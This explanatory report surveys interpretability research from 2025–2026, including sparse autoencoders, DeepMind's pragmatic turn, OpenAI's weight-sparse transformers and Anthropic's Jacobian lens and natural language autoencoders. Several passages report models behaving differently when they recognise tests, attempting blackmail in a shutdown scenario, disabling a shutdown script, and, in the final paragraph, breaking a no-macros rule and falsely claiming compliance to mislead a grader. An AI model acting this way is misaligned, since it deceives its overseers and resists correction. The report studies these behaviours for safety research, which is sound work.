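Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines "match" trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for trained SAEs. They also report baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe what activates a latent. But the table shows that the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline comes close to the trained SAE on both tests. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

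The baseline that did best at editing is also less random than it sounds, because it could still learn a good deal from training. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can satisfy this rule and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

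The study still supports the team's reason for changing course. An SAE can score well on the standard measures without having found the right features, and the artificial data show this more convincingly than the random baselines do. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general.

### From SAEs to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's turn from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability. The team would start from a problem that matters for the safety of very capable AI, find a task on today's models that stands in for that problem, and try the simplest methods first. It called its SAE research a cautionary example. It had improved reconstruction scores for months without learning much about whether SAEs would do what it hoped, and thought it would have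 learned more by testing them on practical tasks from the beginning.

Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. A small team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for awareness of being tested. They then used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. When they subtracted the test-awareness direction, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

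Google DeepMind took the example to show that partial understanding could rescue a safety test that had stopped working. Lindsey's team did not know in any detail how the model recognised tests, and SAEs had not improved on the simple steering direction. But the 8% is an imperfect measure of how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real. The direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour that the tests then detected. Google DeepMind raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. It also noted that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without leading it to attempt blackmail, so the result depends on which direction researchers choose.

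The example fits the Google DeepMind team's conclusions better than its advice. By the team's own account, Lindsey's project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. His team finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a final result, but not particularly helpful along the way. Google DeepMind attributes his team's success partly to unusually good research judgement and partly to early access to new models, where much is left to discover. Most researchers outside the labs don't have that access.

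One of Google DeepMind's projects under the new approach investigated a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Researchers had seen models disable a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. The team read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting, and concluded that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team stopped there because they had their answer and examining the model's internals would have taken a lot of work.

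### Replies to the pivot

The most forceful criticism in the comments was that important discoveries seldom come from people who have planned how their work will be useful. The critic wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, and would have done worse if they had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. The critic thought that safety work of any kind, including interpretability, is reliably beneficial only if it aims at a principled understanding. Rohin Shah, who had signed the March notes, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work could add up to a large reduction in the risks from AI.

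Google DeepMind had anticipated some of this. It accepted that undirected science might produce the biggest breakthroughs, said its own members disagreed about how much of it to do, and wanted part of the field to continue with it. Its argument was about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. It expected the field to have too much curiosity-driven work already, because many researchers enjoy that work most. Another commenter, who had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, thought the field's disappointments had been foreseeable and blamed its reverence for a few leading figures.

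Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the ambitious approach within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares understanding a model to using a debugger. Without one, a programmer has to guess what is wrong from a few printed values, but with one she can watch the program run, and often finds that she had been making several false assumptions. Gao thinks this kind of understanding would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of AI.

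Gao disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. They can also switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. He thinks the difficulty is social, because researchers have little reason to write a paper that passes a stricter test but may explain nothing more impressive than an earlier paper did.

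One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible, since an AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question confidently requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. If Gao would settle for explanations that are only more reliable than today's, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods look for a warning sign and then act on it, so developers could train the sign out of a model without removing the problem. Methods based on deeper understanding might be harder to fool in this way. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from the same month, took a middle position, crediting the pragmatic side with insisting on real behaviour and data but arguing that both sides had missed something.

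### Incentives and the loss of ambitious work

The March notes are evidence against a crude version of the neglect claim, in which labs keep working on their favourite methods whatever the results. Published failures were rare at the time, and Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies showing that SAEs did not help with a practical task. Google DeepMind published another, even though it undermined the lab's own work on SAEs.

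The admission did little harm to Google, though, because Google does not sell SAEs and commercial incentives already favoured methods like linear probing, which performed better. Smith and colleagues expected linear probes to be useful for monitoring advanced models for unsafe behaviour. The experiment also compared two methods that were standard by 2025, so it provides no direct evidence about whether labs neglect nonstandard ones.

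Google DeepMind denied that the later pivot was the team's attempt to prove its usefulness to Google. It said that the team had considerable freedom and that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. Their agreement shows that people can reach the team's conclusion without Google's incentives, but those incentives may still have made the team readier to accept it.

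Whatever the motive, the change probably left less effort at Google DeepMind for ambitious work. Lab interpretability teams are small enough for this to matter. Eight people signed the March notes, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic had five. Google DeepMind also urged researchers in universities and companies to follow its example, which could reduce ambitious work outside the lab. That would be a loss only if ambitious work was not already overcrowded. The team said this was hard to tell, but it believed that pragmatic work was the neglected part of interpretability.

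Some of the team's new working rules particularly disadvantage nonstandard methods. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, though it would allow longer in areas where results come more slowly. It also asks for a stronger justification before studying very small models, because the findings may not apply to large ones, but new methods often have to start on small models. Google DeepMind said it would welcome a complex method from ambitious reverse-engineering or singular learning theory if it demonstrably worked on an important task. Until then, most of the work of developing such methods would fall to other labs and outside researchers.

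## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, the month before Google DeepMind described its turn to pragmatic interpretability, six researchers at OpenAI published a new method for ambitious interpretability. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes language models trained so that almost every weight is zero, which leaves each part of the model connected to only a few others. SAEs and transcoders use a second network to untangle an ordinary, dense model, so the resulting circuits may partly reflect the second network. Gao and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to read circuits from its own weights.

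### Training with almost all weights at zero

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, or piece of text. Researchers call each position in this list a residual channel. Two kinds of block, MLPs and attention heads, read from the channels and add their results back. MLPs process one token at a time, and attention heads move information between tokens. In a dense model, every neuron in an MLP connects to every channel, so one neuron can have thousands of connections.

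Gao and colleagues trained models with a design close to that of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on Python code that later OpenAI models had written. In each training step, a standard algorithm adjusts all the weights, and the program then keeps the largest entries in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The model starts out dense, and the number of weights it may keep falls gradually over about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The team also limited activations, but much less severely, allowing a quarter of them to be nonzero.

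The one exception to sparsity in each model is a dense table of how likely each token is to follow every other token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Pruning the model to one task

Even a sparse model is too large to read as a whole, so the team wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the part of the model that performed each one. In every task, the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. One task tests whether the model can track that a variable holds a set rather than a string.

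The team describes a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than those in many earlier circuits, in which a whole attention head was one component.

To find the circuit for a task, the pruning program gives each node *i* an adjustable number τᵢ. If τᵢ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the program fixes its activation at the average value it has over the training data, which removes any information it carried about the current input. The program then adjusts all the τᵢ to minimise

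task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The task loss measures how little probability the model gives to the right answer. Gao and colleagues usually accepted a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86%. The same nodes have to work for every prompt in the task, so the program cannot choose a different circuit for each input.

Gao and colleagues then interpreted what was left by hand for three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes that made no difference and changed activations to check their descriptions of the others.

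### How the model closes a string

A Python string must open and close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges.

Two of the nodes are neurons in the first MLP. One is positive whenever a token contains an opening quotation mark, single or double, so it acts as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it distinguishes the two types. Each neuron writes its result to a residual channel.

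A later attention head carries the type to the end of the string. An attention head computes a query *q* for the current token, and a key *k* and a value *v* for each token it can look back to. Its output is an average of the values, in which token *j* has the weight

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / [exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …]

In this circuit the query is effectively constant and positive, the key comes from the quote detector, and the value comes from the neuron that records the quote type. Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%, of the attention. The head's output is therefore close to the value at that mark, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. This output raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

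The totals of nine edges and 12 nodes fit this description. Four edges connect two input channels to the two neurons, two run from the neurons to residual channels, and the last three lead into the key, into the value, and out of the head. The nodes are the two neurons, the query, the key, the value, and seven places where a block reads or writes a channel.

Gao and colleagues also counted 41 edges connecting the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. With so few edges, a researcher might be able to find the circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first. That would be a large advance, because researchers who start from a task can only explain behaviour they have thought to test. But some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so the labels "quote detector" and "quote type" are incomplete.

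### Predicting the model's mistakes

The circuit for closing lists gives better evidence that the method explains something real. The model has to end a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. According to Gao and colleagues, one attention head estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

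If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The team tested the full, unpruned model and found that it did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Putting unmatched brackets in a comment before an ordinary list also made the model add a second bracket to the list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that the finding is not limited to sparse models.

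This circuit is much harder to isolate, however. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and components the team left out of its description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task, and they had similar doubts about the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python equally well, pruning both to the same task loss. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges on average. When the team removed only the circuit from a sparse model, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

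If the total size of the model stays the same, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, because more possible connections are available during training. This suggests that bigger models could be both more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had not managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

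The more serious obstacle is that a sparse model needs, by Gao and colleagues' estimate, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model, both to train and to run. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so these units would spend nearly all their time on multiplications by zero that could in principle be skipped. Training takes extra computation because the algorithm also calculates adjustments for the weights that are currently zero.

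Better software would help, and Gao and colleagues list several possible improvements. But they argue that sparse models could not be as efficient as dense ones even on a chip built for sparsity, because the chip would need extra space for wires to carry each weight to the right place.

This is the main objection to interpretable architectures in general. If a design makes models far more expensive, a company that adopts it will fall behind its competitors, and the most capable models will still be ones that nobody understands. When Google DeepMind explained its pivot, it raised the broader doubt that highly complex techniques are often impractical in production on frontier models, and warned that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it". DeepMind was concerned about complexity rather than training cost, but weight-sparse training has both problems. *Sparse Weight Decomposition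 for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the added computation of training sparse models as a reason to look for circuits in existing dense models instead.

Gao and colleagues accept much of the objection. The forum post announcing their work, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, says OpenAI is unlikely ever to pretrain frontier models this way. The team mainly hopes to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, and use it to develop a general theory of how such systems work. That could be worthwhile if large dense models rely on the same kinds of circuit, but it would be less useful for safety if their most important abilities depend on mechanisms that do not appear in smaller models.

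### Bridges to dense models

The team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and placed a "bridge" between the two before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

Training penalises errors in translation. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a computation that starts in one model, crosses a bridge, and finishes in the other. The second penalty matters because two models could represent the same information at some point but use it differently afterwards.

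In the first test, Gao and colleagues found that one channel in a four-layer sparse model recorded the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a string with a double mark, worked out how the sparse channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, they altered a channel that recorded whether a line of code should end with a colon. The effect was in the right direction but weaker.

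Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The tests show that a change they understood in the sparse model had the intended effect in the dense one, but they don't show that both models reach their answers through the same circuit. A steering direction found by comparing two prompts can also change a model's output without revealing how the model works.

Gao and colleagues suggest that bridges could take less compute if the sparse model were trained to match a frontier model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal. This would give up on explaining the whole frontier model, and it is close to what Google DeepMind means by pragmatic interpretability. Their most ambitious method may therefore be most useful for a limited purpose, at least at first.

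### A replication finds unfaithful circuits

In 2026 a participant in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pairs researchers with mentors, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The Fellow pruned the models on three tasks. On two of them, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as OpenAI had found. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ended in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but when the Fellow tested whether they were faithful, they often were not.

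One test used a nonsense version of a real task. In the real task, the model reads the beginning of a sentence about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer is "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the nonsense answers with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about ten nodes for a similar result. The nonsense circuit was larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but a faithful method should not have found a small circuit for the nonsense task.

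A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components, had seen similar problems and explained how they could arise. A large network contains many nodes whose effects cancel out. A program that may delete any combination of nodes can remove one side of each cancellation and produce almost any output. The researcher recommended testing many different deletions, including ones chosen to make the proposed circuit fail. If the circuit really produces the behavior, it should keep working whichever other nodes are deleted.

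The Fellow also tested how circuits handled new sentences. A typical prompt said that Leo was at the store and that Mia urged someone, and the model had to choose "him". Every prompt that the pruning program used had one man and one woman, so the model could choose correctly either by matching the pronoun to the first person or by picking the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second. If both people are men, the first rule still works, but the second always gives the wrong answer.

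The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on these same-sex sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. The Fellow ran the pruning program 100 times from different random starting points and analysed the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits scored well on the prompts used for pruning but gave the right pronoun a probability of almost zero on these sentences, because they had kept only the second rule.

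The Fellow also found nodes whose meaning differed between the full and pruned models. In one case, the full model used attention to find a person's name, but the pruned circuit attended equally to every token. It still got the right answer because its remaining values were large only at names. A reader could therefore learn from that circuit how the pruned model worked and still be wrong about how the original did.

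In the replication, the Fellow deleted nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average. The Fellow chose zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. The replication is therefore not an exact test of OpenAI's circuits. The evidence for the list-closing circuit also goes beyond its size, because the circuit predicted new mistakes by the full model.

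Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits did not meet the strictest standard of faithfulness. In a stricter test, researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs instead of a single average. Early trials had shown that this test was much harder to pass.

The Fellow concluded that the pruning algorithm was at fault, and that the results did not show whether sparse training was promising. A fair comparison would require a pruning method that finds faithful circuits, and then a check of whether those circuits are still smaller in sparse models. Until someone does this, the sixteenfold difference applies only to the circuits that pruning finds, and it may overstate how much simpler the sparse models are.

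### Testing individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by studying one nonzero weight at a time instead of looking for circuits. They asked whether they could briefly describe when each weight mattered. Marin-Llobet is at Harvard, and the paper lists no affiliation for Heimersheim. Their funders included Pivotal Research and Coefficient Giving, but no frontier lab.

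They first set a weight to zero and recorded which of the model's predictions changed. A language model looked at the affected passages and proposed up to 100 descriptions in the form of short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a description, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the description applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

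A recovery of 1 means that the description covers all the places where the weight helps. A weight passed if its best description recovered at least 75% of the effect and the places where that description did not apply recovered no more than 25%. A description that applied everywhere would meet both thresholds without explaining anything, so the researchers also rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text.

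The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the first column, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested descriptions on the text used to generate them, and for the second, on new text. For the last column, they used ten more samples and counted a weight only if its average score was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
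| The Fellow's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| The Fellow's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has the bolder title *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. It reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, the figures from a single test on new text. The stricter test lowers all the percentages but makes the relative difference between sparse and dense models much larger.

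The fairest comparison is between the Fellow's two models, which have the same design and training data. OpenAI's model was trained on Python and Pythia on general text, so the difference between those two could partly reflect their training data. Even the matched comparison is complicated by how a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights. Each weight usually has a smaller effect, which is harder to measure and describe, but this is also part of what makes dense models difficult to understand.

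One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and a researcher who looked only at its activations might call it a number detector. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the descriptions suggest that some of them respond specifically to numbers with one, two or three digits. The weights therefore show how the neuron's general behaviour comes from more specific parts.

The descriptions specify when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. Most refer to a single word or its immediate neighbours, and the Python functions could not easily express ideas like "this phrase refers to a person". The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. About 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model also failed the strictest test. Still, these results are better evidence for sparse training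 than circuit size is, because they don't depend on a program choosing which of many nodes to delete.

### How much OpenAI has invested

Weight-sparse training counts as nonstandard by the rule this report has used so far, because in late 2025 lab teams mostly published on tools for interpreting dense models, such as SAEs, transcoders, probes and steering. Changing the model instead had some precedent. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention work from 2022 that trained models with a different activation function so that more neurons would each respond to a single concept, and machine-learning researchers had long studied sparse training for other reasons. But OpenAI's combination of extreme sparsity and very small circuits was a clear departure from what labs were doing, so the general claim that labs are absent from nonstandard work is false. Since this version of the method began inside a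 lab, it is not an example of lag either.

The case is also evidence against explaining labs' research choices by commercial incentives alone. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to work on safety by design. Weight-sparse training has equally distant benefits, though it isn't safety by design in their strictest sense because it doesn't prove that a model is safe. OpenAI still paid six people to develop a kind of model that costs at least 100 times as much to run as an ordinary one. The staff's taste in research seems to explain this better than profit does, since Gao publicly defends ambitious interpretability.

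It is harder to judge whether OpenAI invests enough. Six authors is a substantial team for this field, about the size of Lindsey's team at Anthropic, though the number doesn't show how much of their time the project took. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work, the team said it hoped to scale the method to larger models next and explain more of their behaviour. ICML's 2026 programme includes *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but that is the original paper, so its inclusion doesn't show whether the project continued.

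A better sign would be investment in the engineering that Gao and colleagues say they need. They postponed work on software for sparse models because it would have slowed their experiments, but thought they were unlikely to scale up drastically without it. If OpenAI builds that software, or trains an interpretable model with well over tens of millions of nonzero weights, it will have made a serious attempt at its own plan. Otherwise, the 2025 paper will look more like an interesting project that the company let a few people pursue.

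OpenAI made it easier for others to continue the research by releasing the models' weights, the circuits and code for displaying them. Outsiders have already used these resources to check the research's claims. The Fellow's training code closely followed OpenAI's, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested one of OpenAI's models directly. Outsiders can do more of this cheaply because the existing models are small. But a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much to build as a dense one, which is probably more than most nonprofits and university groups can afford. If the labs do not pay for it, outside funders are unlikely to be able to.

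## Anthropic's 2026 work beyond feature dictionaries

In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published two new methods for turning its models' activations into words. Both leave the model unchanged, whereas OpenAI changed its model to make it easier to read. Much of the Anthropic team's earlier work relied on SAEs and transcoders, whose features someone then has to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these older tools "don't speak for themselves". The paper, published in May, introduces a method that trains a language model to describe activations in prose. In July the team published the Jacobian lens, which takes much less compute and produces lists of single words.

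### Reading words from a model's middle layers

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it is about to output them. They started from an older technique, the logit lens. In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations by a fixed table of numbers, W, to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies W to the activations of an earlier layer instead. This works well in layers near the end of the model but gives mostly noise in earlier ones, because the same direction can mean different things in different layers.

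The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, adds a translation step. Suppose a researcher changes one number in the activations h at some layer by a tiny amount, and records how much every number in the final layer changes, both for the current token and for later ones. Doing this for every number in h gives a table of effects, which mathematicians call a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 short prompts, so that the result, J, would reflect what an activation generally makes the model say and not its role in one prompt. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for the whole vocabulary are then

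scores = W · J · h

and the highest-scoring words describe the activation. For example, the team gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It answered 49, but when the researchers applied the lens to one layer after another, 21 came to the top first, then 42, and finally 49.

Each token's row in the table W·J is a direction in the model's activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so mixtures of these directions could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations made by adding positive amounts of only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space part is the nearest such mixture to it. These parts never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

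### Comparing the J-space with a global workspace

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, most of them unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to many of those processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space does a similar job, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

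Most of their tests swap one concept for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

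The team also tested directions for concepts that it had found without the lens, because the lens picks out directions that affect what the model says, and changing those could be expected to change what it says. They split each new direction into its J-space part and the rest. The table shows how often swapping each part worked. In the report task, the model named an item it had been told to think of, and a swap counted if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the reasoning task, which used puzzles like the one about the spider, the new answer had to be the most likely.

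| What the team swapped | Report | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the report task and 10–15% in the reasoning task, yet it produced most of the effect. The reasoning result is more impressive because the lens's construction does not guarantee that it will find the intermediate steps of a calculation.

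A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked. Doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

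Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token was similarly selective. Accuracy on two-step puzzles fell to almost zero under the heaviest version, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments barely changed. The model also did much better on school maths problems if it could write out its working. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic says the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates these results.

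The team also found some structural similarities. The lens gave meaningful words only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, and when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once. MLPs amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers also fed the model a blend of two country names. Early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. The team first measured this switch without using the lens. It resembles what neuroscientists call ignition, the sudden entry of information into the workspace.

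The comparison with the brain is weaker for the mechanism, because the brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and sustain each other, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes. Anthropic invited commentaries on the work, including Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The two neuroscientists had helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the research, and they report that the team revised its paper partly in response to their questions.

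### Using the lens in safety tests

In a well-known safety test, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" (which appeared only as the fragment "black"), but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words related to being tested. The share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180.

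Lindsey's earlier steering experiment on the same model had suggested the same conclusion. The new one makes it easier to see what the researchers removed, because every direction has a word attached. But those words include "fake" and "sham", which relate to deceit in general, so removing their directions may have changed more than the model's awareness of the test.

The team also used the theory to design a training method. If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score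 fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for ethical words brought the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing them reversed only part of the improvement.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a dangerous model. Misbehaviour that a model has practised often could become automatic and bypass the J-space. The basic lens also has no entry for concepts that take more than one token. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without revealing what the model was doing with them.

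### Training a model to explain activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around the limits of single words by using whole paragraphs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of an ordinary token and writes a few short pieces of text about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to work out the original activation. If its guess is ĥ, the quality of the explanation is

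score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructor learns by reducing its error directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which explanations that lead to better guesses earn a higher reward.

A verbaliser can score well on this measure without writing text that makes sense to a person. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into gibberish even as their scores rose. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that limited how far the verbaliser could drift.

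Readable text could still contain a hidden code. To check, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text, so it was probably relying on the ordinary meaning. The explanations also got better during training at revealing facts the researchers already knew, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the version for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

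The team could also edit an explanation. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

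### What the explanations found

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian. The word "vodka" in the prompt did not seem to be the cause, because the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language, and they found examples of this when they searched the data. This is the most convincing of their cases because the explanations led to a prediction that they could check against the training data.

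In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance rather than planned to deceive anyone. Attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an output, supported this account. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the explanations described an attempt to mislead a grader. The model had broken an instruction not to use macros and added a line to its code stating that it had used none.

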